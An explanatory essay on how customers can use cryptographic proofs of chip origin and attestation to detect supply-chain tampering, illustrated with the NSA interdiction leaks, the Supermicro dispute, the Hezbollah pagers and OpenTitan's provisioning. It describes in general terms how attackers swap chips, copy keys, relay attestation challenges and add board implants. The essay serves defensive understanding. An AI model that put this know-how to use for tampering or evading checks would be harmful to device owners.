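# Proofs of chip origin: how a customer can detect tampering during distribution

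## How chips are made, shipped and tampered with

A proof of origin, sometimes called a provenance proof, is cryptographic evidence that lets a customer check that a particular maker produced and certified a particular chip. In outline, the chip receives or generates a secret key at the factory, the maker signs a statement vouching for that key, and the customer later tests whether the chip they received still holds it.

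A custody record, the more familiar kind of evidence, is a set of documents or database entries showing who held a device at each step from factory to customer. It is only as reliable as its least reliable entry. A proof of origin lets the customer work backward instead, by checking the device against its certified state at the factory and inferring what happened to it on the way. Backward assurance is the confidence the customer gains from this process.

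Who made a chip, whether anyone altered it after it left the maker, and whether the maker deserves trust are three separate questions. A genuine processor can contain firmware that someone altered after it left the maker. A chip bugged by its own manufacturer may reach the customer unaltered.

### From design to delivery

Suppose a hospital orders a server with a small security chip on its motherboard. The chip holds a secret key and checks the start-up software. It begins as code in which engineers describe how data move between the chip's registers and what logic acts on them. *ZTEE*, an essay on hardware supply chains by the blockchain research group Flashbots, explains that design software then turns this code into a list of logic gates, and the gates into a layered image of the chip. Outside companies contribute to the design before any chip is made. Some license ready-made circuit blocks,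 others sell the design software, and the factory supplies the library of standard cells (small pre-drawn circuits) from which designers assemble the image.

The factory, or foundry, prints that image layer by layer onto a silicon wafer. Some companies, such as Intel, both design and make chips. Many others own no factory and send their design files to an outside foundry, whose staff then have access to both the files and the wafers.

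In the next step, wafer test, technicians lower fine probes onto each die, the small square of silicon that will become a chip, and run electrical checks. Dies that fail should go to scrap. A packaging company then cuts up the wafer, seals each good die in a case with metal contacts and tests it again. Flashbots estimates that packaging, testing and the other steps before delivery may give as many as ten parties access to the chip.

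During provisioning, the chip receives or generates its secret key and the maker certifies it. Makers do this at different points in this sequence and by different methods, and the method determines who could know the key. In key injection, equipment outside the chip generates the key and writes it in, for instance by burning tiny fuses, so whoever runs the equipment can keep a copy. A chip with its own random number generator can make the key internally, so nobody needs to see it, although someone with access to a poorly protected chip might still extract it.

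The finished chip passes to distributors, brokers, freight companies and warehouses. A board manufacturer solders it to the motherboard and loads firmware, the low-level software stored in the hardware. A server company fits the board into a chassis, couriers deliver the server, and the hospital's contractor unpacks it. Repair shops and refurbishers may open the machine again years later. All of these parties can touch the chip, but each sees only its own part of the route. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) describes the same problem for microcontrollers (small self-contained processors), where component suppliers, board makers and integrators control different parts of the life cycle and none has full visibility. The hospital's custody record, if it has one, is compiled from entries made by other companies.

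### Tampering after the chip leaves its maker

In the crudest fraud, dealers pull used chips out of electronic waste, re-mark the cases and sell the parts as new. According to *Nanoscale Silicon Fingerprints for Counterfeit Prevention in Microchips*, these parts fail far more often than genuine new ones. Other doubtful parts come from legitimate production lines, either as test rejects or as chips made beyond the customer's order. In Semiconductor Engineering's *New Rules Put The Squeeze On Semiconductor Gray Market*, Nitza Basoco of the test-equipment company Teradyne said that customers of her former employer had sent back faulty devices. The company found that the parts had failed a test somewhere in the chain and that somebody had distributed them anyway. Estimates of annual losses from counterfeits run from $7 billion to $10 billion. Daniel DiMase, head of the firm Aerocyonics, puts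 the real cost ten times higher once requalification, programme delays and security risk are included.

A reject of this kind is a problem for any proof of origin, because the named maker did make it. Whether it carries a valid certificate depends on whether the maker provisions chips before or after the test it failed.

Printed labels tell an inspector little about a machine, because a sticker can easily be warmed and moved to another one. In a March 2026 press release announcing charges against three people, US Department of Justice prosecutors allege that smugglers staged thousands of non-working replica servers for an inspection after sending the real ones to China. They say that two of the men used a hair dryer to remove serial-number stickers and put them on replicas and boxes. The case concerns export controls, and no court has yet tested the charges.

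Swapping, in which an attacker replaces the device with a look-alike in the supply chain or in storage, takes more preparation. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026), a survey of neurotechnology security, rates swapping as less technically demanding than other supply-chain attacks but equally effective. The substitute could be a cheap clone or a chip that runs the attacker's code.

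An attacker can change a device's firmware without replacing any physical part. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection* locates this risk mainly in programming, repair, refurbishment and depot work, where staff routinely reprogram devices and one more change attracts no notice. Joe FitzPatrick, a hardware security trainer, told The Intercept's *Everybody Does It*, an investigation of supply-chain spying, that a modern server has dozens of components with firmware. Attackers often target the baseboard management controller, a miniature computer that lets administrators restart and repair a server remotely. In August 2026 the security company runZero disclosed more than a dozen new flaws in controllers from HPE, Supermicro, Dell, Lenovo, Huawei and others, and its scans found about 86,000 controllers exposed to the internet, according to TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some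 of the world's most important servers*. An attacker can reach those controllers without handling the server, so altered firmware does not by itself show that the tampering happened in the supply chain.

An attacker can also solder an extra component onto the board. The original chips remain genuine and keep their keys, while the added component intercepts signals on a wire or injects commands. In 2019, Slashdot excerpted a Wired report on researchers who had shown how easily and cheaply an attacker could plant a tiny spy chip this way.

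An attacker may also copy a device's keys and leave the device itself unaltered. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* warns that someone with brief physical access can read out these unique keys without leaving obvious physical evidence. This is the most damaging attack on a proof of origin because the key is the evidence of origin, and whoever copies it can return the original to its box and build an impostor elsewhere.

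### Tampering during design and fabrication

A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuitry. To insert one, an attacker needs access to the design files, the masks (the stencils for printing each layer) or the production line, so *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection* places trojans in design and manufacturing rather than in distribution. Researchers have built trojans that stay inactive during ordinary tests and activate only under rare conditions.

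The change can be very small. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) considers an attacker who only swaps one standard cell for another from the foundry's own library. The attacker could be an outsider who intercepts the layout file or breaks into the foundry's submission portal, or a single employee with access to intermediate files. The paper limits the attacker to such swaps on the ground that no practical defence works against an attacker with essentially unlimited powers.

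Foundries can also cheat for commercial gain. *Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* (2025) lists the fabrication facility as the likely culprit in cloning and overproduction, and testing and recycling facilities as the likely culprits in reverse engineering.

Unlike a swapped chip or altered firmware, a trojan is already in the chip when the maker provisions and certifies it, perhaps in good faith. When the hospital later checks that the chip is the one the maker certified, the chip will pass with the trojan in it.

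### Opened in transit: the NSA shipments

The US National Security Agency (NSA), the country's signals intelligence service, carried out the best-documented tampering in transit. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), an article from an internal agency newsletter. The journalist Glenn Greenwald published it in May 2014, and Der Spiegel released a less redacted version the following year.

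According to the article, the agency intercepts shipments of servers, routers and other network devices on their way to its targets and diverts them to a secret location. There, staff of its hacking unit, Tailored Access Operations, install "beacon implants", which later contact the agency's covert infrastructure. They then repackage the devices and send them on to their original destination. One photograph in the article shows people carefully opening a package, and another shows a "load station" used to install a beacon.

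One operation targeted equipment bound for the Syrian Telecommunications Establishment's internet backbone. A beacon made contact several months later, and the agency found that Syria's mobile phone network ran over the same backbone. This meant it could automatically collect call records, including who called whom and where the callers were. The Intercept describes another operation, from a 2013 slide, in which the agency intercepted an order from a Chinese manufacturer at an overseas location and put beacons into equipment for an internet telephone network.

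These documents show that a state did this, how it did it, and that the method worked at least twice. The newsletter article does not give the number of shipments or specify whether the beacons were extra circuitry or altered firmware, though a 2007 presentation, also from the Snowden files, mentions covert changes to software and firmware "by physical interdiction". The head of the NSA's access and target development branch wrote the article, so its praise for interdiction as among the unit's "most productive operations" is self-assessment. Network Computing's *NSA Allegedly Installs Backdoors On US Network Devices* (2014) reported Greenwald's account that the agency also applied a factory seal, but the published newsletter article mentions only repackaging.

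John Chambers, chief executive of the network equipment maker Cisco, wrote to President Obama that month about the damage to confidence, according to Scuiletti (2014), in *Cisco CEO asks Obama to curb NSA surveillance*. By March 2015 the company was shipping equipment for its most sensitive customers to addresses unconnected with them, hoping that interceptors would not know which boxes to take (The Register, *Cisco posts kit to empty houses to dodge NSA chop shops*, 2015). This makes a shipment harder to identify, but does not help the customer detect whether it was intercepted.

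Other intelligence services have also used the supply chain to spy. According to a US intelligence wiki page cited by The Intercept, France's foreign intelligence agency delivered computers and fax machines to Senegal's security services from 2002 and could read everything on them by 2004. Secure shipping would not have protected the recipients, because the supplier was the attacker.

### The Supermicro dispute

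In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek alleged that operatives of China's People's Liberation Army had placed tiny chips on server motherboards while they were being made in China for the American company Supermicro, and so gained access to servers at more than 30 US companies. The chips supposedly connected to the baseboard management controller. According to Data Center Dynamics' later summary of the allegations, Amazon found the chips while considering buying Elemental Technologies, and Apple then found one too. Bloomberg relied on 17 anonymous sources.

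Apple, Amazon and Supermicro flatly denied Bloomberg's story. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre saw no reason to doubt the companies, and two people whom Bloomberg had quoted by name publicly expressed scepticism. The security writer Schneier (2018) objected in *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story* that an attacker has easier, more effective and less obvious ways to add a backdoor to network equipment. Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told The Intercept that a factory attack is plausible but very risky for the attacker. Implants added on a production line reach many customers, any of whom might inspect the equipment, while interdiction affects only one customer's shipment.

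Supermicro hired an outside firm to test a sample of its boards, including the type in Bloomberg's article and boards bought by the companies the article named. In December 2018 Supermicro announced that the firm had found no malicious hardware, as SecurityWeek reported. Supermicro did not name the firm, but Reuters identified it as Nardello & Co., according to Fortune (2018). The audit is modest evidence because it covered only a sample of boards, and Supermicro paid for it and did not publish the report.

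The absence of a publicly produced spy chip matters more. Bloomberg published a follow-up in February 2021 about alleged US counterintelligence investigations into Supermicro. Hackett (2021), in *Bloomberg’s ‘big hack’ sequel only raises more questions*, noted that the follow-up relied heavily on anonymous or second-hand sources and that no spy chip had turned up in public. Supermicro (2021) denied the new claims and quoted the NSA, which could not confirm that the incident had ever occurred. Bloomberg has not retracted its original story, and no public confirmation appears to have followed.

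A lack of reported supply-chain attacks does not prove that none happened. In a secret 2009 assessment, which The Intercept published in part, US intelligence conceded that victims were unwilling to report such incidents and that the technology to detect them was lacking. But the Supermicro implant was said to be in hardware at dozens of companies, and nobody has produced even the one board that would prove it. The implant is best treated as an attack that could work, but there is no good evidence that it happened.

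### The cryptography in one example

The hospital's crate has arrived, and the hospital wants better evidence than a sticker and a seal. It needs a few standard tools.

A hash function turns any file into a short fixed-length string, and nobody can feasibly find two files that produce the same string. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns "hello" into a string that begins 2cf24dba and "Hello" into one that begins 185f8db3. Changing a single byte of firmware changes its hash just as completely.

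A key pair consists of a secret key and a matching public key. The holder of the secret key can compute a signature on a message. Anyone with the public key can check that signature, but cannot feasibly forge one. Call the maker's secret key *a* and its public key *A*, and the security chip's secret key *b* and its public key *B*. During provisioning the maker signs the chip's public key:

*c* = Sign(*a*, *B*)

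This signed statement, *c*, is the device certificate. Real certificates usually also include details such as a model and serial number. The hospital gets *A* directly from the maker, not from a leaflet in the crate.

The security chip is the server's root of trust, the component (a separate chip or a small part of one) that holds the secret key and makes the first checks at start-up. When the server powers on, the security chip hashes the firmware *f* and records the result, *m* = H(*f*), which engineers call a measurement. The server company has published the reference value *r*, the measurement that an untampered server should report.

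Now the hospital picks a large random number *n*, never used before, and sends it to the chip. This is the fresh challenge. The chip joins *n* and *m* end to end, signs them, and returns its public key, its certificate, the measurement and the signature *t*:

*t* = Sign(*b*, *n* ‖ *m*)

Attestation is the name for this signed report of identity and measurements in answer to a fresh challenge. The hospital makes three checks:

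- Verify(*A*, *B*, *c*): the maker certified this public key.
- Verify(*B*, *n* ‖ *m*, *t*): whatever produced the report can use the matching secret key, and did so after receiving *n*.
- *m* = *r*: the firmware that the root of trust hashed is the expected version.

A clone with a key of its own fails the certificate check. An impostor that replays a recording from a genuine chip fails the signature check, because the recording contains a different *n*. Altered firmware gives the wrong *m*, provided the root of trust measured it accurately.

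In some systems the customer leaves part of this work to an attestation service, which holds a database of public keys from the factory, checks the chip's signed report and issues its own certificate. Flashbots points out that the customer must then assume the service issues no false certificates and nobody in the supply chain kept or extracted a copy of *b*. Anyone with a copy could run any program on any machine and still send the hospital a report that passes all three checks.

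## How a proof of origin supports a conclusion about the journey

The hospital's server has passed all three checks. The hospital now wants to draw the broader conclusion that nobody tampered with the server between the factory and the loading dock, although it does not know who handled the crate for most of that time. This conclusion requires four premises, and cryptography alone guarantees none of them.

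1. The secret key *b* exists only inside this chip.
2. The maker certified the matching public key *B* at a known point in production, after the chip had passed its tests.
3. The device in hand, and not some other machine, answered the fresh challenge.
4. The tampering in question would have destroyed the key or changed a measurement.

The valid signature shows that something used *b* after the hospital chose its random number *n*. Only one chip holds *b*, so the signature came from that chip, which the maker certified and which sits in the hospital's server. If someone had carried out the tampering in question, either the chip would have lost its key and been unable to sign, or the measurement *m* would differ from the reference value *r*. The chip did sign, and *m* matches *r*, so the server is free of that tampering.

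This argument does not depend on any courier, broker or warehouse, so its conclusion would still follow if a thief had kept the server for a month.

The conclusion covers only the server's current condition. If someone altered the firmware and then restored the original, the report would not show it. This does little harm on a new server that holds no data, unless the altered firmware was used to extract the key, in which case the first premise is false.

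### Copied keys and misplaced certificates

If anyone else has *b*, the argument fails at its first step, and key injection makes this hard to rule out. *RFC 9334*, a reference architecture for attestation from the Internet Engineering Task Force, describes how the problem arises in the factory. Encryption can protect a key in transit through the building, but the equipment eventually needs the key unencrypted. Encryption also requires its own keys, which somebody must have installed securely beforehand, so the same problem arises for them. Manufacturers therefore usually combine cryptography with physical measures, which can be as simple as locked doors.

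A chip that generates its own key avoids most of this, though an attacker may still extract the key later, as happened with AMD's EPYC Milan server processors. To detect some extractions, Flashbots suggests requiring the chip to answer random challenges every few minutes or hours. Certain attacks take several hours and probably destroy the chip, so it would start missing challenges. This could protect a server once it is running, but not while it is switched off in a crate, and it would not detect an attack that reads the key without taking the chip offline.

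The second premise can fail even when the private key is secret. The public key needs no secrecy, but the IETF points out that somebody must protect its chain of custody until the maker signs it. Otherwise an attacker could substitute their own public key and get it certified. A proof of origin therefore still depends on custody, but only of a public key inside a factory, which is far easier to watch than a server being shipped across the world.

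What a certificate proves also depends on when it is issued. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Infusing Trust Into The Supply Chain*, Lee Harrison of the chip-design software company Siemens EDA says that his company is helping manufacturers provision chips during testing, once the tester has established that a chip is good. Teradyne's Nitza Basoco adds that factories process the test results afterwards, which can change a pass to a fail. A chip can therefore receive a valid certificate and later be rejected. The maker can revoke the certificate, but this protects only customers who check for revocations.

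The journey starts when the maker certifies the chip. If that happens at wafer test, the journey includes packaging and board assembly, and the fourth premise has to cover whatever could go wrong during those steps. The conclusion does not cover a hardware trojan that was in the design before certification.

### A genuine chip that answers from elsewhere

An interceptor could keep the hospital's real server running elsewhere and deliver a look-alike. When the hospital issues its challenge, the look-alike forwards it over the internet to the real server, whose chip signs it as usual. The look-alike then passes the answer back to the hospital. The certificate, signature and measurement are all genuine, but they describe the real server, not the one the hospital received.

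This is a relay attack. Parno described an early version, which he called the cuckoo attack, in *Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform*. Malware on the user's computer forwards the challenge to an attacker-owned machine containing a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a standard security chip. The TPM's certificate shows that the key belongs to some genuine TPM, but not which computer the TPM is in. Parno wrote out the user's reasoning in predicate logic and derived the contradiction that the computer is both trusted and untrusted. He traced the fault to one axiom, which has the user accept a computer's own report of which TPM it contains.

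Parno proposed replacing that axiom. The user could connect to the chip through a dedicated hardwired port, or someone the user trusts could vouch for which key belongs to which machine. In the hospital's case, the server company could send a list matching each serial number to a public key. An interceptor could no longer use just any genuine chip, but the basement attack would still work because it uses the chip on the list. *Catching the Cuckoo* (2011) deals with this variant, in which the attacker captures the real machine and puts an impostor in its place.

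*Misbinding Attacks on Secure Device Pairing and Bootstrapping* (2019) describes earlier work that divides the task into two checks. An existence check uses ordinary attestation to establish that a genuine chip responded. A residence check establishes that this chip is inside the particular device. The hospital has so far made only existence checks.

Proving that a chip resides in a particular device is difficult. *On the Root of Trust Identification Problem* (De Oliveira Nunes, Ding and Tsudik, 2020) defines a secure protocol as one that has only a negligible chance of accepting a key from a chip outside the chosen device, then considers the obvious candidates. Plugging a cable into the device stops a nearby impostor from answering over the air, but malware inside the device can still forward the messages to a distant machine. If the chip there refuses any challenge that does not arrive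 through its own cable port, an accomplice can plug a cable into that machine and repeat the challenge. This works because the chip has no way to determine which device it is in.

Their own solution uses a fingerprint as the challenge. The user touches a sensor wired directly to the chip, so an attacker would have to clone the finger in real time to repeat the touch elsewhere. The scheme suits phones and laptops, but it assumes that nobody has changed the hardware. The hospital cannot assume that about a server that strangers may have opened.

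Parno showed that disconnecting the server from the network is not enough on its own, since an attacker can extract the key from a TPM they own and load it into the malware, which then works without a network connection. Isolation works better combined with the list of keys. An impostor cut off from every network, including any hidden radio link, would need either a copy of the listed key or the listed chip itself, moved onto the impostor's board.

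A customer can also time the answer, since a relayed message has further to travel. Parno judged this method infeasible because TPMs at the time took half a second or more to identify themselves, with considerable variation. A signal travelling at light speed could circle the earth about four times while an average TPM computed one signature. *Catching the Cuckoo* nevertheless proposed a protocol that times a TPM's signed reports to detect forwarding over a fast link.

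*5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for checking the location of chips over mobile networks, finds replayed and forged messages easy to reject but still treats relays over optical fibre as the central challenge. Response times vary even without an attack, so the checker has to allow some tolerance, which an attacker can use to hide the extra distance. Light travels about 200 kilometres through fibre in a millisecond, so a tolerance of one millisecond on the round trip could let a chip 100 kilometres away pass the check.

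An attacker can also pair a report from one machine with certificates from another. *TEE Anchor* (2026) considers an attacker who obtains a genuine report from a machine in their possession and presents it with a certificate chain that a reputable organisation has published for its own machines. A checker who does not notice that the report and the chain belong to different machines accepts both. The paper proposes a defence, but treats supply-chain compromise of the hardware as out of scope and makes each organisation responsible for its own procurement.

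### Tampering that leaves the report unchanged

The fourth premise can hold for one kind of tampering and fail for another in the same server. It holds for a swapped security chip, which lacks *b*, and for altered start-up firmware, which changes *m*. It fails for an extra component soldered onto the board, because the key stays in place and no measurement covers the wiring. It also fails for altered firmware in any part of the server that the root of trust does not measure.

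In *Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations*, Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues (2026) warn that attestation usually covers only a few components, and that a clever adversary can use this to mislead the customer. They use ordinary TPMs and Linux to build attestations in layers that report on successive parts of the system, and they measured a performance overhead of about 1.3%. Layering brings more of the system under the fourth premise, but it is unlikely to reveal a component that only listens on a wire.

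A measurement can also be wrong. With a TPM, software on the machine computes the hashes and sends them to the chip to store. An interceptor who moved the genuine chip to another board might therefore send it the expected values.

The measurement can also be out of date. As the IETF explains, a fresh random number shows that the chip signed the report recently, but the chip may have stored the reported values long before. If someone alters a server while it is running, the server can keep reporting the clean measurement from its last start, so the hospital should restart the machine before checking it. The hospital also needs to protect its own copy of the reference value *r*, because an attacker who can change *r* to match the altered firmware doesn't need to make the chip report a false measurement.

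### Compared with a custody record

A custody record supports a different argument, that nobody tampered with the device because each holder was trustworthy and passed it directly to the next. This assumes that every holder behaved properly, but the record contains only their names and dates. A courier on the list may have opened the crate or left it unattended for an hour. The argument also fails if a single entry is missing, since anyone might have had the device during the gap.

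A custody record becomes less reliable as the chain gets longer. Suppose, for illustration, that ten companies hold the server in turn, and each one's entry has an independent 99% chance of being both accurate and free of tampering. The chance that this is true of all ten entries is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. Extra handovers do not in themselves weaken a proof of origin, although each gives someone another opportunity to attack the assumptions it relies on.

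The record may refer to the wrong device. Harrison recalls that manufacturers used to mark the package, and that anyone could copy the mark and make 100 replicas. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* notes that it is hard to get strong evidence that an individual microcontroller is authentic and unmodified before it goes into a product.

Semiconductor Engineering argues that buyers need an authenticated chain of custody as well as provenance before they can trust a supply chain. This view has some merit, because a failed device check cannot show where the tampering took place or who did it. The culprit could have worked at the board factory, in a warehouse or for the hospital's own contractor, or could have altered the firmware remotely after someone plugged the server in. The custody record at least gives investigators a list of people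 to question.

The two kinds of evidence are most useful together. If the server passed a sound check at the distributor on Monday and failed another sound check at the hospital on Friday, the investigators can ignore everyone who held it before Monday. Industry schemes that attach a signed certificate to each manufacturing step are meant to produce this kind of record.

### A formal definition and its bound

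*CA-less Mutual Co-Signing of Documents over a Unidirectional Visual Channel* (Diikun, 2026) formally defines part of this inference. The paper is about two phones that sign a document together without a server or a certificate authority (an organisation that vouches for public keys), but its definition of provenance soundness fits any chip that generates a key and attests to it.

The definition takes the form of a game. A forger produces a public key *B*\*, a challenge *n*\* and an attestation token *τ*\*, which is the chip's signed evidence about the key. The token should contain the hash H(*n*\* ‖ H(*B*\*)), which ties the key to the challenge. The forger wins if the verifier accepts the token and at least one of these is true:

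- No genuine secure chip generated *B*\*.
- The verifier never issued *n*\*, or the token contains a different hash.

The forger's advantage is the probability that a forger with realistic computing power wins. Diikun proves that

Adv(provenance) ≤ Adv(attestation) + Adv(hash)

The first term on the right is the chance that the forger breaks the maker's attestation scheme, making it accept either a key from outside genuine hardware or a challenge it never bound to that key. The second is the chance that the forger finds two inputs with the same hash. In the proof, every win by the forger falls into one of these two cases, so if both chances are tiny, the forger's overall chance of winning is tiny too.

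The result assumes that the maker's attestation scheme works, that the hash function is sound and that the verifier uses each challenge only once. The paper's threat model also assumes that the chip never leaks its key and that the verifier holds an authentic copy of the maker's root key, the public key at the top of its chain of certificates. Diikun acknowledges that the scheme therefore still depends on trusting the hardware manufacturer, and that anyone who compromises the manufacturer's root breaks the provenance of every key under it.

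The bound is correct but modest, because much of it restates the assumption that attestation works. Its omissions matter more to the hospital. A relay does not count as a win in this game, since the chip in the basement is genuine and the challenge is fresh. Copying a key after a genuine chip has generated it does not count either, and only the separate assumption about leaks rules it out. The definition also leaves out the rest of the device, including firmware and added components. It covers only the key's origin and the freshness of the answer, so the hospital has to justify everything else separately.

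### How much a pass is worth

The premises are rarely certain, so it helps to treat a pass as evidence and ask how much it should change the hospital's estimate. All the numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose that someone tampers with 1 server in 10,000. In 60% of these cases the attacker alters firmware, in 25% swaps a chip and in 15% adds a component to the board. Altered firmware passes the check 2% of the time, swapped chips 1% and added components always. Untampered servers pass 99.9% of the time. Among a million servers, the results look like this:

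| True condition | Servers | Pass rate | Servers that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered firmware | 60 | 2% | 1.2 |
| Swapped chip | 25 | 1% | 0.25 |
| Added component | 15 | 100% | 15 |
| Untampered | 999,900 | 99.9% | about 998,900 |

After a pass, the probability of tampering is

16.45 / (16.45 + 998,900) ≈ 1.65 in 100,000

The risk was 100 in a million before the check, and passing the check cut it about sixfold, to 16.45 in a million. Added components account for 15 of that 16.45, or about 91%. Making the check perfect against altered firmware and swapped chips would only lower the risk to 15 in a million, so the hospital would do better to spend any further money on inspecting the board for added components.

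These rates also assume that attackers do not adapt. An attacker who knows about the check will prefer the method that always passes it. If every attacker switched to adding components, all 100 tampered servers would pass and the check would be useless, even though the cryptography had not changed.

About 1,083 of the million servers fail the check, but only about 84 of those, or roughly 1 in 13, have been tampered with. The others fail for ordinary reasons, for example because a distributor installed a legitimate update that is missing from the published reference values. A failed check therefore justifies an investigation, but it is not enough on its own to accuse anyone of tampering.

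Suppose that attackers have copied the key and every attack passes. The 100 tampered servers all pass, along with about 998,900 untampered ones, so the probability of tampering after a pass is still 1 in 10,000. A pass is then no evidence against tampering, but the hospital would see the same result on its screen as if the key had not been copied.

### Pagers from a hostile supplier

On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers carried by members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia and political party, exploded across Lebanon. *Operasjon «Grim Beeper»* (Skille, 2026), an investigation for the Norwegian broadcaster NRK, puts the toll at 12 dead and nearly 2,000 injured. According to L'Orient Today, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said in November 2024 that he had approved the operation.

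Hezbollah's exploding pagers bore the brand of Gold Apollo, a Taiwanese company. Gold Apollo said that BAC Consulting, a firm in Budapest, had made them under a brand agreement (Fortune, 2024). The Algemeiner's *Israel Used Shell Company to Make Hezbollah's Exploding Pagers* relays a New York Times report that BAC was an Israeli front, and that Israel had manufactured the pagers itself, with the explosive PETN in the batteries, rather than tampering with existing ones during production or distribution. The seller was a former Gold Apollo sales representative whom Hezbollah trusted and who had a licence for the brand, according to the Washington Post account that Schneier quotes in *More Details on Israel Sabotaging Hezbollah Pagers and Walkie-Talkies*.

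None of these accounts mentions device certificates. If the pagers had carried them, the result of a check would have depended on whose public key the buyer used. Gold Apollo's head told NPR that the pagers were entirely different from his company's designs and contained a chip it does not use (Michigan Public, 2024). A check against a Gold Apollo key would probably have failed, and Hezbollah would have learned that the company on the label had not made the pagers. But a buyer who knew about the licence might have expected the check to fail, and a brand owner that licenses its name could also let the licensee issue certificates.

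If BAC had been the certifying maker, the check would have passed, even with secret keys, properly timed certificates and fresh answers. Hezbollah could have concluded that nobody had altered the pagers since they left the maker. On the reported facts, that would have been right, because the explosive was already inside them when they left. A state that buys chips from a rival has to consider that the chips may also have been compromised before they left the maker.

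The fourth premise would also have failed, because an ordinary attestation does not measure a battery. If Gold Apollo had made the pagers and an interceptor had replaced the batteries in transit, the electronics would still have passed attestation.

A custody record would have been no more useful, since a complete and truthful one would have led back to BAC. The planners had also prepared for a buyer who looked into the product's background. They created fake online stores and posts about it, according to a Reuters investigation in The Times of Israel's *You want to ensure that if they look, they find something*. A former agent also told CBS News about fake advertisements and testimonials.

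They had prepared for physical inspection too, with a detonator that Reuters' source described as invisible to X-rays, but they seem to have been less confident that the pagers would pass it. Ynet's *New details reveal how Israel protected Hezbollah pager operation after suspicions emerged* (2026) reports remarks, released by the military censor, in which the former defence minister Yoav Gallant said that Israel had killed a Hezbollah member who suspected the pagers and had destroyed testing equipment that arrived in Lebanon. Israel set the pagers off when it learned that some were already being examined. Netanyahu has said that Hezbollah had sent three of them to Iran for inspection. Both men have reasons to tell the story to their own advantage, but they agree that the prospect of somebody examining the pagers themselves forced Israel to act.

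## OpenTitan: a chip that proves its origin to a new owner

OpenTitan is an open-source design for a root-of-trust chip. Its developers publish the circuit code, the firmware and much of the factory procedure, so an outsider can see how the chip gets its secret key and what a later owner can check.

Google started OpenTitan in 2018 with commercial, academic and non-profit partners. lowRISC, a non-profit company in Cambridge, England, hosts the project. Since 2009, Google had shipped devices with root-of-trust chips bought from other companies. According to Google's *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon* (2025), the company had limited or no access to the chips' source code, and by 2014 it had concluded that it needed its own design.

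The Taiwanese company Nuvoton makes the first production chips, which now ship in Chromebooks (laptops that run Google's ChromeOS). Google said in *OpenTitan shipping in production* (March 2026) that it expected to use them in its data centres later that year. Other buyers may have to wait. Ran Klier, who markets the chip at Nuvoton, told The Stack in 2025 that selling it on the open market would take much more support and service, and called it "a long term product".

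### Provisioning in untrusted factories

OpenTitan's documents distinguish the Silicon Creator, which manufactures, tests and certifies the chip, from the Silicon Owner, whose keys determine which software it runs. In OpenTitan's security model, a design company, a foundry, a packaging and test firm and a provisioning company may together act as the Silicon Creator.

These companies are not all trusted equally. OpenTitan's *Device Provisioning* specifies that the wafer foundry and the packaging and test firm are not trusted with the chips' own keys or the keys that sign certificates. Apart from the chip itself, the only equipment on the factory floor that may hold these secrets is a provisioning appliance, which is a server attached to a hardware security module (HSM). An HSM is a hardened device that signs with its keys without releasing them.

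The chip's protection against its own factory starts with its life-cycle states, which control whether it runs code and whether anyone can look inside. The chip records its state in one-time programmable memory, so nobody can reverse a change. OpenTitan's *Device Life Cycle* defines these main states:

| State | Runs code | Debug and test access | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAW (new die) | No | None | Testing, with a token shared by all chips |
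| TEST_UNLOCKED | Yes | Full | Locking, or one of the final states |
| TEST_LOCKED (in transit) | No | None | More testing or a final state, with a token |
| DEV (software development) | Yes | Processor debugging only | RMA, with a token unique to the chip |
| PROD (normal use) | Yes | None | RMA, with a token unique to the chip |
| PROD_END (normal use) | Yes | None | Scrap only |
| RMA (returned to the maker) | Yes | Full | Scrap only |

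At wafer test, the equipment sends a token (in effect a password) that takes the die out of RAW. The equipment then calibrates and tests the circuits and writes a device identifier, which may include the wafer's lot number and the die's position on the wafer. The factory can lock the chip for the trip to the packaging firm. If a thief intercepts it, the locked chip runs no code and has no working debug port.

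The packaging firm unlocks the chip, tests it again and moves it to the PROD state, which disables the debug and test ports. The chip gets its root secrets only after this move. The hardware blocks them during the test states, when anyone with a probe might read them out.

The maker certifies a chip only after the packaged part has passed its tests, so a dealer in failed parts should have no valid certificates to go with them. The certificate is not evidence that the chip was safe from tampering during packaging, because packaging happens before certification.

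Debug access returns only when a chip goes back to the maker for fault analysis. OpenTitan's *Provisioning System* describes how the project guards the token that allows this. Each chip has its own token and stores only a hash of it. The appliance encrypts the token so that only an offline HSM can recover it, and keeps no copy. Before the chip enters RMA, the hardware erases everything the owner stored. A buyer who wants to rule out renewed debug access can ask for chips in PROD_END, but the maker then cannot use it to find out why a chip failed.

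### Generating or injecting the key

OpenTitan supports on-chip key generation and key injection. For on-chip generation, the chip loads a provisioning program and checks the maker's signature on it. The program draws random numbers from the chip's own source, stores the root secrets, derives a key pair and exports only the public key.

For injection, the appliance generates the root secrets. The chip first creates a temporary key pair and sends out the public half. The appliance encrypts the secrets so that only this chip can decrypt them, and the chip accepts them only from a sender listed in the signed program. The packaging firm's test equipment relays the message but cannot decrypt it.

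Injection thus keeps the key from the packaging firm, but not from the appliance. Its advantage is speed. According to OpenTitan's *Device Attestation*, an appliance can generate good secrets much faster than the chip can. The published factory program, OpenTitan's *ft_personalize.c*, appears to generate the device secrets on the chip, because the only value it waits for before creating them is the hash of the RMA token. A customer cannot confirm this from the certificate, because the specification has no field that records where the key came from.

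With either method, the appliance must avoid certifying a key that somebody made up on a laptop. The chip and the appliance therefore share an authentication key *k*. When the chip exports its public key *B* with its device identifier *i*, it adds a tag:

*w* = MAC(*k*, *i* ‖ *B*)

A message authentication code (MAC) is a checksum that only someone with the key can compute. The appliance computes the MAC itself and signs the certificate only if its result matches the one it received. It then sends the certificate to a registry, where the maker can also publish revocations.

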